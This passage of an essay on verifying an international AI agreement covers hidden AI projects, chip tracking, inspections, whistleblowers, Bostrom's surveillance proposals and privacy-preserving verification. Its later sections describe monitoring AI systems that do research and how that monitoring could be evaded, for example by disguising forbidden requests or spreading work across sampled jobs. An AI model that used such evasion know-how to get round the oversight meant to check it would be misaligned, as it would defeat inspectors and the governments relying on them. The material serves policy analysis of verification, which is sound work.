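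Governments also have to decide what to do when a country won't let inspectors in. Syria allowed the IAEA one visit to the bombed site, in June 2008, after it had cleared the wreckage and put up another building. The inspectors found traces of uranium, and Syria refused them further access. The agency took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, without waiting for proof of what the country was hiding. The delay over Syria mattered little because the reactor had already been destroyed, but a hidden AI project would keep running while governments argued about the evidence.

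## How better surveillance changes what can be hidden

American analysts had overhead images of Syria's reactor before they knew it was a reactor. AI that compares satellite images with shipping records and bank transfers might help them recognise hidden projects sooner. But governments can also use AI to hide projects, for example by replacing experts who might reveal them.

### A race between hiding and finding

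David Allison and Stephen Herzog modelled this race for nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give each side a score. *P* measures how well a government can hide a weapons programme, using technologies such as 3D printing and AI that stands in for skilled staff. *D* measures how well everyone else can detect one. The chance of detection depends on the gap between the two scores:

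chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(*κ*(*P* − *D*) + *θ*))

The number *κ* controls how sharply the chance changes with the gap, and *θ* shifts the whole curve. The chance never falls below 0.10, because even a government that hides its work very well can be unlucky. With their values of *κ* = 0.4 and *θ* = 0, a ten-point change in the gap makes a large difference.

| Gap (*P* − *D*) | Calculation | Chance of detection |
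|---|---|---|
| −5 (detection ahead) | 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^−2) | 89% |
| 0 (level) | 0.10 + 0.90 / 2 | 55% |
| +5 (concealment ahead) | 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^2) | 21% |

Without the floor, the chance at a gap of 0 is exactly 50%, as Allison and Herzog intend. The gap looks like 0.5 in their text because the 0 is followed by a period and an endnote number, 5. They also print an early version of the formula with its sign reversed, which would make better concealment easier to detect. The version above has the right sign.

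The starting values look too favourable to the watchers. Allison and Herzog set *D* at 50 and *P* at 20 for 2025, a gap of −30, which makes detection practically certain under the formula. They chose *κ* to match the International Atomic Energy Agency's aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material, but the formula gives 90% only when *P* is about five points below *D*. Even 90% may be too high, since inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme until 1991.

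Allison and Herzog use the model to compare possible futures, not to forecast. They assume that concealment improves smoothly, up to a ceiling of 120, as companies improve general-purpose AI for ordinary customers. Detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to broader inspection rights. Their "moonshot" replaces two modest upgrades in detection, in years 3 and 7, with three large ones in years 1, 3 and 6. The table shows when concealment overtakes detection under the modest upgrades, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a bomb within ten years.

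| Time for concealment to double at first | Concealment overtakes after | Undetected attempt, modest upgrades | Undetected attempt, moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

In the fastest case, the moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months. The table assumes that governments try to build a secret bomb equally often whatever their chances of getting away with it. If more of them try once they see that they can, the risk in the fastest case rises to 76%, or 59% with the moonshot.

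Allison and Herzog say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but this doesn't follow from their formula. When concealment is far ahead of detection, the share of attempts that go undetected would fall only from 90% to 85%. They are more convincing when they suggest that governments should also limit the spread of dangerous technology and give each other fewer reasons to want a bomb.

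### What carries over to AI

In AI projects, too, hiding probably improves smoothly while finding improves only occasionally, but Allison and Herzog's scores do not apply because they chose them for nuclear weapons. A hidden AI project would also have to escape detection for years, whereas each attempt in their model faces a single chance of discovery. If the 10% floor applied every year, a project lasting seven and a half years, like the one with 1.5 million H100-equivalents described earlier, would have a 55% chance of exposure before it finished.

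AI projects need chips much as bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and all of these are hard to make and have few producers. Better software for hiding a project does not give it more chips, but better algorithms reduce the number it needs, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: stopping known sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. Inspectors can still do the other two jobs, because they can track each chip from the factory and, as a last resort, cut the power to a site.

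Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Those chips could fill at most about 2,000 sites of 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, or about 2.5 million sites of eight chips.

Watchers have more success with trade records. C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, spent two years testing whether machine learning could find illicit nuclear trade in public data. According to NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, their tools searched more than four million records and produced 50 new leads, and the American government added at least ten of the companies and people they identified to an export control list. NTI concludes that evasion may one day be impossible. The listings show that the method finds real smugglers, but not how many it missed. C4ADS's search for restricted AI chips, described earlier,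 has the same limit.

Monitoring may have to keep improving just for an agreement to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause their most advanced AI work. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the point where the other stopped, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved.

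### Agreeing to be watched

Surveillance also works better when the people being watched have promised not to obstruct it. Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union would not let foreign inspectors count its missiles, and the United States did not want to sign limits it could not check. From 1960, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile sites, and eventually each country could count the other's silos without entering its territory.

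The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, protected this arrangement. It allowed each country to check the other with its "national technical means of verification", which Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls a polite way of saying spy satellites. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The promise about concealment did not require changes to existing building practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

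Under the arrangement, American satellites caught at least one serious violation. In 1983 they found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, added to the protection by letting each country ask the other to move some of its mobile missile launchers into the open so that satellites could see them.

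Treaty promises not to hide missiles last only as long as the treaties. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had already refused inspections under it (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Surveillance satellites still work, but New START no longer obliges either country to leave its missiles where they can be seen.

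An AI agreement could copy the rule against concealment by forbidding governments to disguise data centres or put them underground. A disguised site would then be evidence of a violation, even if the government that found it didn't know what the computers inside were doing. But finding a data centre, unlike finding a missile silo, does not show whether it breaks the rules, so the agreement would also have to protect ways of learning what happens inside.

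### Research on a few chips

Some of the work that advances AI doesn't need a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a ban on dangerous AI research. It reports an estimate by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett that the developers of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, created about half of the new methods used in those models with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power.

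Eight H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide.

The limits on training runs in the draft treaty that Scher uses as his example would not catch such experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitoring those of more than 10^22. Eight H100s at full speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Barnett's threshold for a small innovation is about 10^21 calculations in total, which the same chips could finish in a day and a half.

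But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher cites two leading Google researchers who say that finding the promising ideas takes bigger tests, and a study that found the benefit of several important innovations depends on the amount of compute. A secret team could therefore use a few chips to collect many ideas without knowing which would improve a leading model. To find out, it would need a cluster large enough to attract attention or access to one that inspectors already watch.

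### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations known to be capable of forbidden research, five at declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. He points to the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant who exposed a government's project would need a different arrangement, because there might be no penalty to share and they might have to flee. Scher suggests that other countries offer asylum to the informant and their whole family.

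Inspectors could interview researchers and officials likely to know about a project, a right that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would help an innocent scientist but might silence one whose government was running the project.

Lie detectors would be a poor way to screen AI researchers for involvement in covert projects. Suppose 20,000 people have the skills to advance AI and 20 of them work on a covert project. A test that flagged 80% of the project's members and 10% of everyone else would flag 16 members and about 2,000 innocent people. Scher accepts that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, and would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

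He proposes international search warrants for buildings and computers, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper, since it lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No country has used this right, so nobody knows whether a powerful government would obey.

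Inspection would be easier at companies that admit to having the staff and chips for advanced research. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could do the same at the leading laboratories. AI tools could read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, but the inspectors would need to know that the company had provided all of it. At least five employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that their company was doing no forbidden research. This would cost little, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent cheat.

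Scher would also have inspectors review some research before publication, because a published method could help a covert project. Plan A's total research transparency would let anyone see the same work. Both proposals expose developers to outside checks, but Scher would accept more secrecy towards the public.

Checks on declared chips would rely on the need to test new methods at large scale. Inspectors would examine the code of training runs on big clusters for undisclosed methods, so a team that had developed an idea on a hidden machine would risk exposure as soon as it tried to use a large declared cluster. The checks would fail only if the team also had a large hidden cluster, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

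Making the research illegal would discourage many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The threat of prison should work well on companies and academics, but it won't deter staff whose government has ordered them to do the work.

### When AI systems do the research

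A covert project currently needs both chips and people with rare skills. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people have those skills, few enough for intelligence agencies to pay attention to many of them. If AI systems could do the research, a project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Few people could then expose it, as with a company's secret intelligence explosion.

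Smaller models might be able to do AI research on ordinary consumer hardware. Keeping their weights secure would therefore matter as much as counting chips. If a developer published the weights of a model that could do this research, every covert project could use it.

AI systems doing research on declared chips would be easier to supervise than human researchers. Inspectors could record everything a model reads and writes and have other AI systems search the records for forbidden research. Scher expects this to raise fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people's conversations. Inspectors could also restrict the chips to running models on an approved list.

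Both methods have weaknesses. A user can disguise a forbidden request as a harmless one, and nobody can yet prove that a model on the approved list is incapable of dangerous research. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so the monitoring would have to cover almost every relevant cluster, not only the largest ones.

### The price of finding everything

As dangerous projects come to need fewer chips, finding every project means watching more ordinary places, including universities, offices and eventually homes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what a society would have to do if a catastrophic technology became that easy to use.

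Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban the research, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, and governments could not remove glass and metal from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever happened to them, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Bostrom calls the world vulnerable if technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing crimes or at cooperating with one another. He doesn't claim to know that the world is vulnerable, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

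Bostrom's most extreme remedy is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers could send police or a drone. He estimated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. For today's population, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

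He also lists what could go wrong. Dictators could use such a system to prevent rebellion, majorities could use it against unpopular minorities, and people might stop saying anything provocative. A world government with these powers might never permit a better system to replace it. Bostrom says that the possibility of a vulnerable world is a reason for more surveillance, but he does not say whether the reasons against it are stronger.

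How intrusive surveillance must be to control superintelligence depends on how much computing power it takes to build. While it takes a huge data centre, governments can watch the rare materials it needs, as they can with a real nuclear bomb. If it took very little computing power, they would have to watch the whole population, as they would if a nuclear bomb could be made from glass and a battery. Every improvement in algorithms reduces the computing power needed and so makes the eventual surveillance more intrusive, which favours an early agreement.

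The Panopticon Bostrom describes is badly suited to finding secret government projects, since the government would operate it. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse unless they had reliable ways to settle disputes. An AI agreement requires governments to be able to inspect each other.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering during China's Cultural Revolution leads her to betray humanity. He proposes trying to predict which technologies will be dangerous and reducing the appeal of totalitarian movements before building anything like the Panopticon.

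A novel is weak evidence for how often surveillance creates plotters, but we can work out how many it would have to create to outweigh its benefit. If surveillance stopped 99% of plotters, it would still reduce the danger unless it made them at least 100 times as common. If it stopped only half of them, doubling their number would cancel the benefit. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is oppressive and not very effective.

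A government with the power to prevent disasters might also use it for something else. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes this objection and gives the example of farm subsidies, which governments keep for political reasons although economists have long considered them wasteful. Commenters replied that Bostrom was describing what would be necessary if a particular kind of technology existed, not recommending a surveillance state in all circumstances. One added that people might need unusual surveillance only for certain activities and for a limited time. The reply is fair to Bostrom, but governments would still need a way to ensure that temporary powers ended.

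Scher shares some of these worries, warning that governments could misuse the mechanisms he proposes for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He sees little risk of this from protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also concede that their draft treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current AI race opens more.

### Checking without seeing

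Inspectors might be able to learn whether a company is obeying the rules without reading its code or its customers' conversations. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes ways to control exactly what information passes from one party to another. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) compares these methods to the protections on a letter. An envelope hides the letter from the postman, a signature shows who wrote it, and a wax seal shows that nobody has altered it. The writer can also leave out private details and send the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open.

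A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of proving a statement without revealing anything else, is the closest thing AI has to a sealed envelope. A company would first give inspectors a fingerprint of its model's weights, like the fingerprints described earlier for dangerous findings. With each answer from the model, the company would supply a proof that the answer came from weights matching the fingerprint. Inspectors could check the proof without seeing the weights.

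*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs for simple models of tabular data that took less than a second to produce and about a third of a second or less to check. But *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that for the leading models, the extra computing for such proofs would be orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use, and that none of the four suppliers it examined sold such a system.

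*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cheaper alternatives that require more trust. A chip can run a model inside a protected area and sign a statement about what it ran, but inspectors have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several parties can run the same job and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest.

| Method | What inspectors have to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
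| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | Far too high for leading models |
| Protected area on a chip | The chip's maker and its design | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal work, in tests on older image models |
| Several parties run the same job | At least one honest party | Another full run for each extra party |

Inspectors could do less work by repeating only a random sample of a company's jobs, say 1%. If the company has spread a forbidden training run over 300 jobs, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If it has done a forbidden experiment in ten jobs, the chance is only about 10%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large projects than small ones.

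All these methods check work that a company has declared. A valid proof shows that a computer did what its owner said it did, but not that the work was harmless or that the owner has no other computers. To find undeclared work at a known site, inspectors could compare the work its chips could have done with the work in its records. If the records of a site with 100,000 chips accounted for 98% of its capacity, the missing 2% would equal the work of 2,000 chips, enough for 250 separate groups of eight.
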